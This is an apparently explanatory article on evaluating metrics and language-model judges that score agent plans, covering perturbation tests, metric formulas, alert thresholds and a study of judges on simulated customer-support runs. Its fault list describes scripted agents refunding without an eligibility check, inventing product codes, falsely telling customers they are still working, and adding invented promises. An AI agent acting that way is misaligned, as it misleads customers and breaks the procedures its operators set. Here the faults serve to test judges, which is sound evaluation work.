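How much the wrong label matters depends on whether the tester counts compression as damage. Kanda and colleagues do, and they expect the same score as for a removal of the same severity, so the wrong label barely affects their results. If a tester treats compression as harmless, perhaps because people will carry out the plans, the wrong label would put a seriously damaged plan among the harmless ones. The tester would then record a false alarm when a judge correctly marked that plan down.

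Only ten of the 90 variants checked were compressions at 50%, and the one failure was among those ten. If the ten were a random sample, this result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. There are 4,973 variants of this kind, so anywhere from about a dozen to about two thousand of them could have lost an action. Losses also seem most likely under heavy compression, because halving a plan means fitting an average of two actions into each new step.

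All 90 inspected variants came from WikiHow, one of the collection's seven sources, so the inspection provides no direct evidence about plans made of function calls or plans for simulated household tasks.

### How much damage is 10%?

The number of steps to edit comes from the formula

N = max(1, ⌈|V| × α⌉)

where |V| is the number of steps in the plan, α is the nominal severity (0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), and the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. For a five-step plan at 10%, 5 × 0.1 is 0.5, which rounds up to one step. But one step out of five is 20% of the plan.

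The formula is from Kanda and colleagues. The percentages in the next table come from applying it to plans of three lengths, not from their paper.

| Steps in the plan | Nominal 10% | Nominal 30% | Nominal 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 step (20%) | 2 steps (40%) | 3 steps (60%) |
| 6 | 1 step (17%) | 2 steps (33%) | 3 steps (50%) |
| 10 | 1 step (10%) | 3 steps (30%) | 5 steps (50%) |
| **Target score for removal and compression** | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.5** |

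The target score is what an ideal metric should give the damaged plan. For removal and compression, Kanda and colleagues set it at 1 minus the nominal severity and describe it as the fraction of the plan that remains. The two are equal in a ten-step plan. In a five-step plan, the targets are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, but the fractions that remain are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A metric that measured these fractions perfectly would therefore score 0.1 below the target every time and look too harsh.

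This rounding affects much of the collection, because more than three quarters of the plans have five to seven steps. A seven-step plan at a nominal 30% loses three steps, or 43%. The formula always rounds up, so the errors don't cancel out. They also make plans of different lengths hard to compare, since a nominal 10% damages twice as large a share of a five-step plan as of a ten-step one.

The tester can fix this by recording N and the length of each plan, then using 1 − N/|V| as the target. This target still wouldn't measure harm, but it would match its description.

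For rephrasing, the target stays at 1 no matter how many steps the model rewords, because the instructions are supposed to mean the same as before. That target is right if the rewording kept the meaning, but you can't tell that from the number of changed steps.

### Should a careful merge lose marks?

A compressed plan could pass manual inspection only if it kept all of its original actions. Its target score still falls as fast as if the steps had been deleted. A ten-step plan has a target of 0.5 whether its steps are merged into five complete ones or half of them are removed.

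Kanda and colleagues justify this by the rule of one tool call per step. The argument is reasonable for software that can run only one tool per step. It also fits the work of Qiao and colleagues, who wanted each step to be the smallest unit that an agent could execute. Their volunteers discarded test plans whose steps combined several subtasks.

The argument works well for the two sources made of function calls, where each call has its own step, but it doesn't fit all the plans in the collection. For the household, shopping and operating-system tasks, Qiao and colleagues explain that one step per action was hard to achieve because the actions depend on what the agent finds along the way. An agent told to find a potato may have to open one cupboard or ten. The WikiHow plans don't come with a list of available actions, and if their steps never corresponded to tools, merging two of them can't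 break a rule of one tool per step.

Rahmani and colleagues, whose plans also come from wikiHow, chose the opposite rule. Their judge accepts a plan with broader or finer steps than the reference, as long as it includes the necessary actions. This rule seems better for everyday procedures that a person will follow.

Even if merging steps does cause harm, there is no evidence that it is as harmful as deleting them. An engineer can split a merged step again because the text still names both actions, but restoring a deleted step requires knowing what was there. The team's manual inspection checked whether each edit followed the instructions, not how bad its effects would be. A metric that scores a complete merged plan above a plan with missing steps must miss at least one of the two targets, although most people would probably agree with its ranking.

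A merge can also damage a plan even if it mentions every action. Chang and colleagues give the example of a glazed nut recipe that says to cook the nuts on high for 15 minutes with the lid on, then on low for two to three hours with the lid off. A model's version said only to cook them on low heat, stirring occasionally, until the glaze thickened. This counted as a critical failure because a cook couldn't reliably follow it without the times and settings. The model had written this plan from scratch, but careless compression could easily produce the same result.

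Before choosing a target score for each merged plan, the tester therefore needs to know whether all the actions and settings are still there and whether the executor needs them in separate steps. If they are all there and the executor doesn't need them in separate steps, the target should be 1.

### Labelling essential and optional steps separately

Labeling each step of a plan as essential or optional before deleting any lets the tester report results for the two kinds separately. Random deletion won't produce enough variants that lose only optional steps. If a quarter of the steps are optional, a single random deletion will hit an optional step about one time in four, but three random deletions will all be optional less than 2% of the time. Plans missing several steps would then nearly always be missing an essential one, and the tester couldn't tell whether a judge was reacting to the importance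 of the missing steps or just to their number. The tester should therefore create some variants by deleting two or three optional steps and no essential ones.

A language model can suggest these labels, but a person should make the final decision. When Chang and colleagues asked five models whether 200 procedures contained a critical failure, the models agreed with the majority of human annotators 76.5% to 83% of the time. A tester who relied on one of these models could expect people to disagree with about a fifth of its labels, which is a lot for labels meant to serve as the correct answers.

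### Checking that the meaning survived

Tests that reword questions have stricter checks than the plan collection does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026) had a model reword questions and threw out any version that shared too many words with the original. A model judge then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a separate language model checked that each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that the meaning was the same in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set of questions.

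The word filter would not work well on short plan steps. It rejected a pair if the shared words made up 80% or more of the shorter text. "Bring the water to the boil" contains every word of "boil the water", so the filter would reject a good rewording. A check on how much the text changed is still useful, because a judge's verdict of "same meaning" means little if the text has hardly changed, as *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text, points out. It therefore reports the verdict alongside the edit distance, a measure of how many characters changed. The judge is also a different, stronger model than the one that does the rewording, so the two are less likely to overlook the same mistake.

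Short technical phrases are the riskiest to reword. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives the example of "standard deviation" becoming "variance measure". Variance is the square of standard deviation, so an agent that took the new wording literally would ask for a different number.

A program can catch some of these changes by comparing the quantities and names in each pair of steps. For an experiment on document editing, Laban, Schnabel and Neville wrote software that splits a recipe into ingredients, quantities and steps before comparing two versions (*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, 2026). The software treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg as the same, but lowers the score sharply if 200 g becomes 800 g.

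A second reader who didn't write the rewording should check whatever the program can't settle, and that reader needs a definite question to answer. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much models depend on the wording of a prompt, treats two prompts as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same. The closest test for a plan step is whether an executor that took both versions literally would perform the same actions with the same inputs. Asking only whether the plan would still reach its goal is too lenient, because an agent can reach the goal despite a bad instruction.

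### Recording positions and adding a control

The tester should record the number of each deleted step and whether the deleted steps were adjacent. A step's position can affect the score regardless of how much its deletion harms the plan. Some metrics compare steps that have the same number in the two plans, so deleting the first step misaligns every later pair, while deleting the last step misaligns none. The tester can also use the recorded numbers to have a program confirm that every remaining step matches the original word for word.

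The last addition is a control, a plan that goes through the same process without any deliberate edit. Language models often make changes that nobody asked for. Laban and colleagues had 19 models edit documents and then reverse the edits, which should have restored the originals. After one round trip, GPT-4o, the main generator for the plan collection, scored 45.6% for how well the result matched the original. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8%.

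Those documents were far longer than a six-step plan and the edits were more complicated, so GPT-4o's losses on plans should be much smaller. The weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest mostly garbled it. Lost content is still a concern because a removal test deletes content on purpose, and accidental losses would be easy to mistake for deliberate ones.

The simplest control is to ask the generating model to return the plan unchanged, then score the copy against the original. Suppose the copy scores 0.97 and a plan with one step removed scores 0.90. If the model makes similar stray changes in both cases, the deletion accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.10 drop from a perfect score of 1.00.

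A team with LLEXUS's problem needs a second control. It should generate the plan several more times from the same guide, have an engineer pick out the versions that do the same job, and score those too. Their scores show how much the metric varies between plans the engineer would accept. If acceptable plans often score 0.85, an alarm set at 0.90 will lead engineers to inspect many plans with nothing wrong.

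## Testing the metrics that score plans

An alarm set at 0.90 is useful only if the score falls when a plan loses something it needs and holds steady when only the wording changes. To see which scores do this, Kanda and colleagues ran six automatic metrics on all of their damaged plans. Two compare the plans' structure, two count shared words, one compares meanings and one compares the order of the steps. Many of the results follow from the formulas by simple arithmetic, but in two places they don't, and a tester who copies the published formulas may get quite different scores.

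### How software pairs up the steps

Before software can tell that a step is missing, it has to work out which steps in the new plan correspond to which steps in the reference plan. The two structural metrics do this with sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two steps is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

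similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the steps have little in common.

The method comes from Qiao and colleagues. Their software compares every reference step with every step in the new plan and ignores any pair whose similarity is below a threshold. A matching algorithm then pairs steps one to one to maximize total similarity. Any step left over counts as unmatched. Qiao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, while Kanda and colleagues use 0.8. The higher threshold makes false matches less likely but misses more steps that were only reworded.

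### Chain F1 and Graph F1

Chain F1 measures how many steps the two plans share in a workable order. Let *l* be the largest number of matched steps that appear in the new plan in an order the reference allows. Then:

precision = *l* / (number of steps in the new plan)

recall = *l* / (number of steps in the reference plan)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Extra or unrecognised steps lower precision, and missing steps lower recall.

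Suppose the six-step tea plan loses two steps. The four remaining steps all match in the right order, so *l* is 4. Precision is 4/4 = 1 and recall is 4/6, which gives an F1 of 0.8. Suppose instead that the plan has all six steps, but taking out the tea bag comes before waiting four minutes. Only five steps fit the reference order, so precision and recall are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83.

A plan that starts with the tea bag gets full marks, because the software lists the orders that the reference graph allows and uses whichever fits the plan best. Plans with many parallel steps can have a very large number of orders, so Qiao and colleagues list at most 20. That covers every possible order for 96% of their test plans.

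Graph F1 uses the same formulas but replaces *l* with *k*, the number of steps in the largest piece of graph that the two plans share. For any two steps in that piece, either both plans link them directly or neither does. In one of Qiao and colleagues' examples, a user asks for three unrelated jobs: scanning a log file, looking up a network policy and fetching some publicity figures. OpenAI's o1 model wrote all three steps correctly but made the second and third depend on the first. Since the jobs can happen in any order, Chain F1 is 1. The largest shared piece contains only the policy lookup and the publicity figures, so *k* is 2 and Graph F1 is 0.67.

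The Microsoft test barely measures this difference. None of its three edits changes only the links, and the average Chain F1 and Graph F1 never differ by more than 0.01. Yet models that write plans from scratch seem to get the links wrong often. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 averaged 67% on Chain F1 and 52% on Graph F1. A team that worries about lost dependencies should add a fourth edit that deletes or reverses a link without changing the steps.

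### BLEU, GLEU, BERTScore and Kendall's tau

BLEU began as a measure of machine translation. In its usual form, it is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the new text is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the new text. Without this penalty, a plan consisting of one step copied from the reference would get the maximum score.

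GLEU pools all the sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of two shares:

GLEU = min(shared sequences / sequences in the new text, shared sequences / sequences in the reference)

BERTScore uses embeddings of individual words in context, so a synonym can earn most of the credit that an exact match would. For each word in the new text, the software finds the most similar word in the reference:

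precision = average, over words x in the new text, of the highest similarity(x, y) for any reference word y

Recall is the same average taken over the words of the reference, and F1 combines precision and recall as before. Kanda and colleagues use BERTScore to compare the two plans' first steps, then their second steps, and so on. If one plan is longer, they ignore its extra steps at the end.

Kendall's tau looks only at order. Take every pair of steps that appears in both plans. The pair is concordant if the plans agree on which step comes first, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n shared steps:

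tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Swapping the last two tea steps makes one of the 15 pairs discordant, so tau is 13/15, or 0.87. The formula compares two lists without using the graph, so starting with the tea bag makes two pairs discordant and lowers tau to 0.73, even though the tea comes out the same.

### The average scores

Each table cell lists the average scores at nominal severities of 10%, 30% and 50%, in that order. The last row gives the target scores that Kanda and colleagues set in advance.

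| Metric | Steps removed | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.90 / 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.66 / 0.44 | 0.96 / 0.91 / 0.85 |
| Graph F1 | 0.90 / 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.66 / 0.45 | 0.97 / 0.91 / 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79 / 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.66 / 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.67 / 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 / 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
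| Kendall's tau | 0.81 / 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.46 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| **Target** | 0.90 / 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.70 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

A single score is hard to interpret without knowing how the plan was changed. Plans typically get a BLEU score of about 0.5 whether they have lost 30% of their steps, had 50% merged, or had 50% harmlessly reworded.

### Most of these metrics measure length when steps disappear

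If a plan loses some steps and the rest stay the same, precision is 1 and recall is *s*, the share of steps kept. Chain F1 is then 2*s*/(1 + *s*). The reported averages of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.61 correspond to *s* = 0.82, 0.61 and 0.44, which are lower than the nominal 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 because of rounding in short plans.

The same three values of *s* nearly reproduce the BLEU and GLEU results. The surviving text is copied from the reference, so almost all of its word sequences match and BLEU reduces to the brevity penalty. If steps are about equally long, that penalty is exp(1 − 1/*s*), which gives 0.80, 0.53 and 0.28, compared with reported averages of 0.79, 0.52 and 0.29. GLEU should be close to *s*. The reported values of 0.80, 0.58 and 0.42 are slightly lower, probably because deleting a step breaks the word sequences that crossed its boundaries.

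When a plan loses steps, Chain F1, BLEU and GLEU all measure roughly how much shorter it has become, regardless of whether the missing steps were essential or minor. Deleting "boil the water" and deleting "wait four minutes" both give a Chain F1 of 0.91. The two deletions also get nearly the same BLEU score and nearly the same GLEU score, because both steps are three words long. When all three scores drop together, an engineer therefore has only one piece of evidence, and counting steps would provide most of it.

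### Two results that don't fit the formulas

Deleting steps doesn't change the order of the ones that remain, so Kendall's tau should be 1 for every clean removal under the printed formula. The reported averages are instead 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44, almost exactly the shares of steps kept.

This suggests that the scoring software penalises missing steps, perhaps by multiplying tau by the share of steps that remain. Kanda and colleagues' definition includes no such penalty, so only the code behind the scores could confirm it. A length penalty also can't fully explain the scores. Merging shortens plans as much as removal does, so a length penalty alone should produce about the same scores, but tau falls further, to 0.74, 0.46 and 0.17. Merging neighbouring steps doesn't reverse the order of anything either.

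The discrepancy matters because Kanda and colleagues recommend using tau to detect merged steps, with an alarm when it falls below 0.65. Anyone who follows the printed formula or calls a standard statistics library will get a tau of 1 for nearly every shortened plan, so the alarm would almost never go off.

Deleting a step can lower Graph F1 more than Chain F1. Suppose a plan runs in a straight line from step 1 to step 6 and a tester deletes step 3. The new plan links step 2 directly to step 4, but the reference doesn't, so the common piece of graph can't include both steps. That leaves *k* = 4, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and Graph F1 is 0.73. Chain F1 for the same plan is 0.91.

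Qiao and colleagues remove unmatched steps and their links from the new plan before they look for the common piece. That wouldn't remove the bridging link, because it joins two matched steps. But in the Microsoft results, Graph F1 and Chain F1 have the same averages at every severity of removal, so the bridging links seem to have barely lowered the scores.

This could happen in several ways. The software may ignore bridging links, or it may compare only the shapes of the graphs, in which case a chain of five steps always fits inside a chain of six. The damaged plans may have had a gap where the bridge should be. Deletions at the start or end of a plan need no bridge, so a collection made up mostly of those would also show no difference. The published definition isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

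Testers can at least find out what their own software does by scoring the six-step example. The score is 0.73 if the software penalizes a bridging link and 0.91 if it doesn't. The difference can change decisions because the recommended alarm for missing steps goes off below 0.75. A single deletion from the middle of a six-step plan triggers the alarm if the metric penalizes bridging links, but otherwise it takes three deletions.

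### Why rewording lowers the structural scores

Rewording a step leaves the graph unchanged, so Chain F1 and Graph F1 should stay at 1. In the Microsoft test, Graph F1 fell below 1 for 19.55% of reworded plans at 10% severity, 42.47% at 30% and 59.18% at 50%. Kanda and colleagues attribute most of these drops to the way steps are matched. If the new wording has a similarity of 0.78 to the old, for example, it misses the 0.8 threshold and the software counts it as a new step.

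Nearly all the plans have ten steps or fewer, so at 10% severity only one step is reworded. The first percentage is therefore close to the chance that a single reworded step loses its match, about one in five. If each reworded step ran that risk independently, plans with two or three of them would be affected 35% to 48% of the time, and plans with three or four would be affected 48% to 58% of the time. Most plans have two or three reworded steps at the middle severity and three or four at the highest, so the reported rates are about what the matching problem alone would produce.

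A failed match lowers a plan's score more than a deletion does. Deleting a step shortens the new plan, so precision stays at 1 and only recall falls, whereas failing to match a reworded step lowers both.

| Six-step plan | Chain F1 if the steps are deleted | Chain F1 if the steps are reworded and unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| One step affected | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Two steps affected | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Three steps affected | 0.67 | 0.50 |

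A plan with two unrecognised rewordings sets off the alarm at 0.75, while a plan that has lost two steps altogether does not.

Lowering the matching threshold would let the software match some of the reworded steps it missed. It might also make the software pair steps such as "open the valve" and "close the valve", which differ by one word but have opposite effects. Kanda and colleagues left a retest at a lower threshold for later work.

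### Why BERTScore rises when more steps disappear

BERTScore averages 0.68 for plans with 30% of their steps removed and 0.72 for plans with 50% removed. With nearly 5,000 plans at each severity, this rise of 0.04 is too large to be due to chance. The comparison by position probably causes it.

If the tea plan loses step 4, "pour the water into the mug", the software compares five pairs of steps. The first three pairs are identical, but "wait four minutes" is compared with "pour the water into the mug", and "take out the tea bag" with "wait four minutes". If the plan loses steps 4, 5 and 6 instead, only three pairs remain, all identical, so the plan gets a perfect score even though it leaves out pouring the water.

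Kanda and colleagues chose this rule because the structural metrics already penalise missing steps, and they didn't want BERTScore to count the same loss again. But the rule still penalises a deletion heavily if it comes early in the plan, and not at all if it comes late.

Position may also explain why BERTScore is much lower for merged plans (0.41 at the mildest severity) than for plans with steps removed (0.81), even though both edits usually shorten the plan by one step. An early merge misaligns nearly all the steps after it. If the generating model copied its worked examples, which drop the last step and merge the first two, deletions would tend to come late and merges early, so merged plans would score lower. Checking this would require knowing where every edit was made.

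### What the sensitivity figure hides

To summarise how quickly each metric reacts, Kanda and colleagues calculate a sensitivity. If m₁₀, m₃₀ and m₅₀ are a metric's average scores at the three severities, then:

sensitivity = ½ × [(m₁₀ − m₃₀)/0.20 + (m₃₀ − m₅₀)/0.20]

The middle score cancels out, which leaves 2.5 × (m₁₀ − m₅₀). A metric that hit every target would have a sensitivity of 1 for removal and merging and 0 for rewording. Graph F1 comes fairly close, with 0.72 for removal, 1.04 for merging and 0.29 for rewording. BLEU has 1.23, 0.88 and 0.88, so all three edits change it strongly, including rewording, which should not affect it.

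The middle score cancels out of the average sensitivity, so the average can't show whether a metric changes direction. BERTScore falls at a rate of 0.67 between 10% and 30% removal, then rises at a rate of 0.20 between 30% and 50%. Its average sensitivity is 0.24, which could be mistaken for a gentle decline throughout.

The formula also ignores any change in score between an intact plan and 10% damage. BERTScore's sensitivity to merging is only 0.23, the lowest of any metric, but its average has already dropped to 0.41 at the mildest severity, so it has little further to fall. The sensitivity alone would misleadingly suggest that merging steps barely affects BERTScore.

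Sensitivity also doesn't describe how much individual plans vary. When steps are removed, the standard deviation of Graph F1 is 0.06 at every severity, while BERTScore's is between 0.26 and 0.30. A gap of 0.1 between two plans is therefore meaningful for Graph F1 but means very little for BERTScore. Before using the sensitivity figure, a tester should look at the scores for intact plans and for each severity, along with their spread.

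The metrics were broadly as sensitive on plans of five to seven steps as on plans of eight to fifteen. The collection has too few longer plans to determine how the metrics behave on long industrial workflows.

### The recommended alerts

Kanda and colleagues recommend one main alert for each kind of change. They set the thresholds from the average scores, aiming to pass plans with about 10% damage and flag those with about 30% or more. The table shows how often each alert goes off for individual plans at 10%, 30% and 50% damage.

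| Edit and severity | Removal alert (Graph/Chain F1 below 0.75) | Merging alert (Kendall's tau below 0.65) | Rewording alert (BLEU/GLEU below 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed, 10% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 13.5% |
| Steps removed, 30% | 58.4% | 70.5% | 92.2% |
| Steps removed, 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Steps merged, 10% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Steps merged, 30% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 40.5% |
| Steps merged, 50% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
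| Steps reworded, 10% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Steps reworded, 30% | 9.8% | 1.4% | 58.8% |
| Steps reworded, 50% | 21.5% | 1.7% | 91.8% |

The removal alert misses 41.6% of plans that have lost a nominal 30% of their steps. Kanda and colleagues explain that a threshold near the average score will catch only about half of the plans. Short plans make this worse, because their length can decide the result regardless of which steps are missing. At this severity, a six-step plan loses two steps and scores 0.80, so it passes. A seven-step plan loses three and scores 0.73, so it is caught. A five-step plan loses two and scores exactly 0.75, the threshold, so the result can depend on how the computer rounds the score.

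Single deletions nearly always pass. The tea plan without "boil the water" scores 0.91, and the alert goes off for only 2.9% of removals at 10% severity. The designers intended this, since they treat 10% as mild damage. But in a six-step plan, 10% damage means losing one step, and that loss may cause an outage.

Rewording is supposed to be harmless, so every time the rewording alert goes off for a reworded plan, it is a false alarm. This happens for 58.8% of plans at 30% severity and 91.8% at 50%. A better threshold wouldn't fix this, because the alert detects changes in wording, which are not faults. Kanda and colleagues suggest using BERTScore alongside it to check whether the meaning has changed, but BERTScore also drops to 0.79 on average when half the steps have been harmlessly reworded.

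On these figures, the tau alert detects removals better than the removal alert does. At 30% severity, it catches 70.5% of removals, compared with 58.4% for the removal alert, and raises false alarms on 1.4% of reworded plans, compared with 9.8%. This result holds only for tau as the Microsoft team's software calculated it, and it is unclear what that calculation was.

False alarms matter more when real damage is rare. Suppose a team regenerates 100 plans, of which 90 have 30% of their steps harmlessly reworded and 10 lose 30% of their steps. At the rates in the table, the F1 alert would flag about 15 plans, 9 of them undamaged, and miss 4 of the 10 damaged ones. The BLEU/GLEU alert would catch 9 of the 10 damaged plans but flag about 62 plans, 53 of them undamaged.

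Kanda and colleagues also suggest filtering plans with the cheap metrics and using a model judge, which costs half a cent to one cent per plan, only for ambiguous cases. This could save a lot of money at scale, but damaged plans that the filter accepts never reach the judge, so the filter needs a lower miss rate than these default thresholds give.

### Setting a threshold on one's own plans

The Microsoft thresholds are starting points, and Kanda and colleagues advise teams to adjust them based on how many misses and false alarms they can tolerate. A team can do this by comparing scores from acceptable plans with scores from damaged plans.

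The acceptable set can be the regenerated plans that an engineer has already approved as a control. Suppose there are 160 such versions of 40 plans, and the team accepts false alarms on 5% of them, or eight. It sorts the 160 scores and puts the threshold between the eighth and ninth lowest, say at 0.84.

To make the damaged set, a program deletes one essential step from each of the same 160 versions. Using the regenerated versions is better than using the original references, because a faulty plan in real use will usually have harmless rewording as well as a missing step. Each damaged plan in the Microsoft collection was meant to have only one kind of edit, which makes damaged plans easier to tell from harmless ones than they would be in practice.

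The team then counts how many damaged plans score below 0.84. If 90 out of 160 do, the alert catches 56% of single missing steps. Raising the threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. If no threshold gives an acceptable balance, the team needs a different metric.

These rates should come from plans that were not used to choose the threshold, since a threshold nearly always looks better on the plans used to set it. All versions of a plan have to go in the same set, either the one for choosing the threshold or the one for measuring the rates. The rates will still be rough estimates. Eight false alarms out of 160 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 10%, and the range is wider if versions of the same plan tend to fail together.

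A single threshold is also stricter for short plans, because deleting one step lowers Chain F1 by 0.09 in a six-step plan but only 0.04 in a twelve-step plan. The team could set separate thresholds for short and long plans. It may be simpler to skip the score and show the engineer which reference steps have no match in the new plan. The software already identifies these steps when it calculates Chain F1, and a message such as "no match for *boil the water*" is far more useful to an engineer than a score of 0.91.

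### Scores and success in execution

The main limit of these results is that Kanda and colleagues never compared the scores with whether the plans worked when executed. A metric that hit every target would measure editing accurately, but it might still predict poorly whether a plan works. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) makes the related point that metrics comparing an agent's text with a reference suit single replies, but don't directly measure whether the agent follows its policy or uses its tools correctly.

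In an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, plans that only partly matched the reference plans still helped an agent. They trained a small model to write plans and gave its plans to GPT-4 as guidance for simulated household tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 27% to 41% on one set of tasks and from 28% to 47% on another. Yet across all kinds of task, the small model's plans had an average Graph F1 of only 0.70, even with the more lenient matching threshold of 0.6. Plans of that quality would often trigger the Microsoft alert. The alert could still be right, because a plan can be better than no plan and still be a bad replacement for an approved one. But Qiao and colleagues didn't report whether plans with higher scores helped more, which a team would need to know to choose a threshold.

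Part of the Microsoft collection could answer that, because some of its plans come from ALFWorld, the simulator that Qiao and colleagues used for those household tasks. A tester could run the intact and damaged versions there and see whether the plans that lose the most marks are also the ones that fail.

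## Testing language models that act as judges

Kanda and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, grade their damaged plans. Unlike the automatic metrics, a model given both plans might treat "bring the water to the boil" and "boil the water" as equivalent, and rate a tea plan without this step as useless.

### A judge that ignores wording

The judge compared each changed plan with its reference and gave it one of six scores.

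| Score | Meaning | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect match | 1.0 |
| 4 | Only one minor step missing | 0.8 |
| 3 | Minor reordering, or one non-critical step missing or extra | 0.6 |
| 2 | Several key steps missing, or wrong steps added | 0.4 |
| 1 | Major flaws that break the core logic | 0.2 |
| 0 | Completely incorrect or irrelevant | 0.0 |

The judge had to match the steps of the two plans by content and list any that were missing, extra or out of order. It then had to choose a score and check it against the rubric. Kanda and colleagues ran the prompt three times on each pair of plans and averaged the scores.

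| Edit | 10% severity | 30% severity | 50% severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Steps merged | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Steps reworded | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The judge almost completely ignored harmless rewording. Among the automatic metrics, only Kendall's tau did as well.

The judge was much worse at measuring how much was missing. Its average score fell by 0.28 between 10% and 30% removal, but by only 0.04 between 30% and 50%. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 at 30% and 50% removal, so a single score is of little use for telling which of those two amounts a plan has lost.

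The rubric may be partly responsible. On the original scale, 0.36 and 0.32 are 1.8 and 1.6, just below the score for a plan with several key steps missing. A six-step plan loses two steps at 30% severity and three at 50%, and "several" could describe either. A rubric based on the number of missing key steps might separate the two severities, but Kanda and colleagues tested only this rubric.

The rubric also doesn't make clear whether a plan that lacks one minor step should get a 3 or a 4. Even a 4 is only 0.8 on the normalised scale, so a judge that follows the rubric can't reach the target of 0.9 for mild removal. None of the scores describes a plan whose steps have been merged without losing anything.

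At 10% removal, the scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The judge may have penalised the loss of essential steps more than the loss of optional ones, as it should. The overlap between scores 3 and 4 could also explain the variation. To find out, someone would have to label the deleted steps as essential or optional and compare the scores.

Having the reference plan made judging easier for GPT-4o. A team that regenerates approved plans will have a reference, but when a team grades a plan for a new task, the judge has to know what the plan should contain without one. These results don't show how well GPT-4o would do that.

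### From plans to records of action

Some of the most careful tests of judges use trajectories, which record what an agent did rather than what it was told to do. If a trajectory has no eligibility check, the agent didn't make one, and a judge can check the agent's claims against the tools' responses. The same test design can therefore be used for plans, but the scores from these tests don't carry over to them.

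Mohammadi used the simulated customer-support desk to make 100 clean runs and 300 runs with one fault each. The clean runs came from a fixed script that always follows the desk's procedure. To make each faulty run, a program changed the script at one point and ran it again in a fresh copy of the desk, so the tools' responses matched the changed actions. Each faulty run therefore has an exact label for what went wrong and where, without human annotation.

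There are 50 runs for each of six fault types:

- The agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.
- It requests the policy for an invented product code.
- It issues a refund without checking eligibility.
- It checks eligibility but refunds the wrong amount.
- It stops early and tells the customer it is still looking into the request.
- It does everything correctly but adds an invented promise to its reply.

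### Paired discrimination

Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, doesn't show how often the judge wrongly flags clean runs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs. Its F1 score still looked respectable at 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty, so a judge that flagged everything would usually be right.

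Mohammadi's main measure, paired discrimination, exposes this problem:

paired discrimination = share of damaged items flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The score equals 1 if the judge flags every damaged item and none of the originals, and 0 if it flags damaged and original items equally often. It also equals the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the damaged item, minus the number in which it flags only the original, all divided by the total number of pairs.

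The 100 clean runs included the originals of 251 faulty runs, which gave 251 pairs. The 8B judge flagged both runs in 248 pairs, only the clean run in three, and only the faulty run in none. Its paired discrimination was (0 − 3)/251, or −0.012, so its verdicts did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

The same judge named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct flags, so it seems to have detected something about the faults even though its yes-or-no verdict was worthless. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, and that prompt may have caused the poor verdicts.

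### A judge can't detect a fault that isn't in its input

Mohammadi tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, in two ways. In the first test, the model received the desk's procedure, the customer's request and the agent's final reply, but none of the steps in between. Mohammadi instructed it in the prompt not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones, for a paired discrimination of +0.163. In the second test, the model received every step and had to check each one against the procedure. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones, for a paired discrimination of +0.829.

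| Fault | Reply-only judge: faulty runs flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: faulty runs flagged | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented product code | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Eligibility check skipped | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Wrong amount refunded | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
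| Stopped early | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

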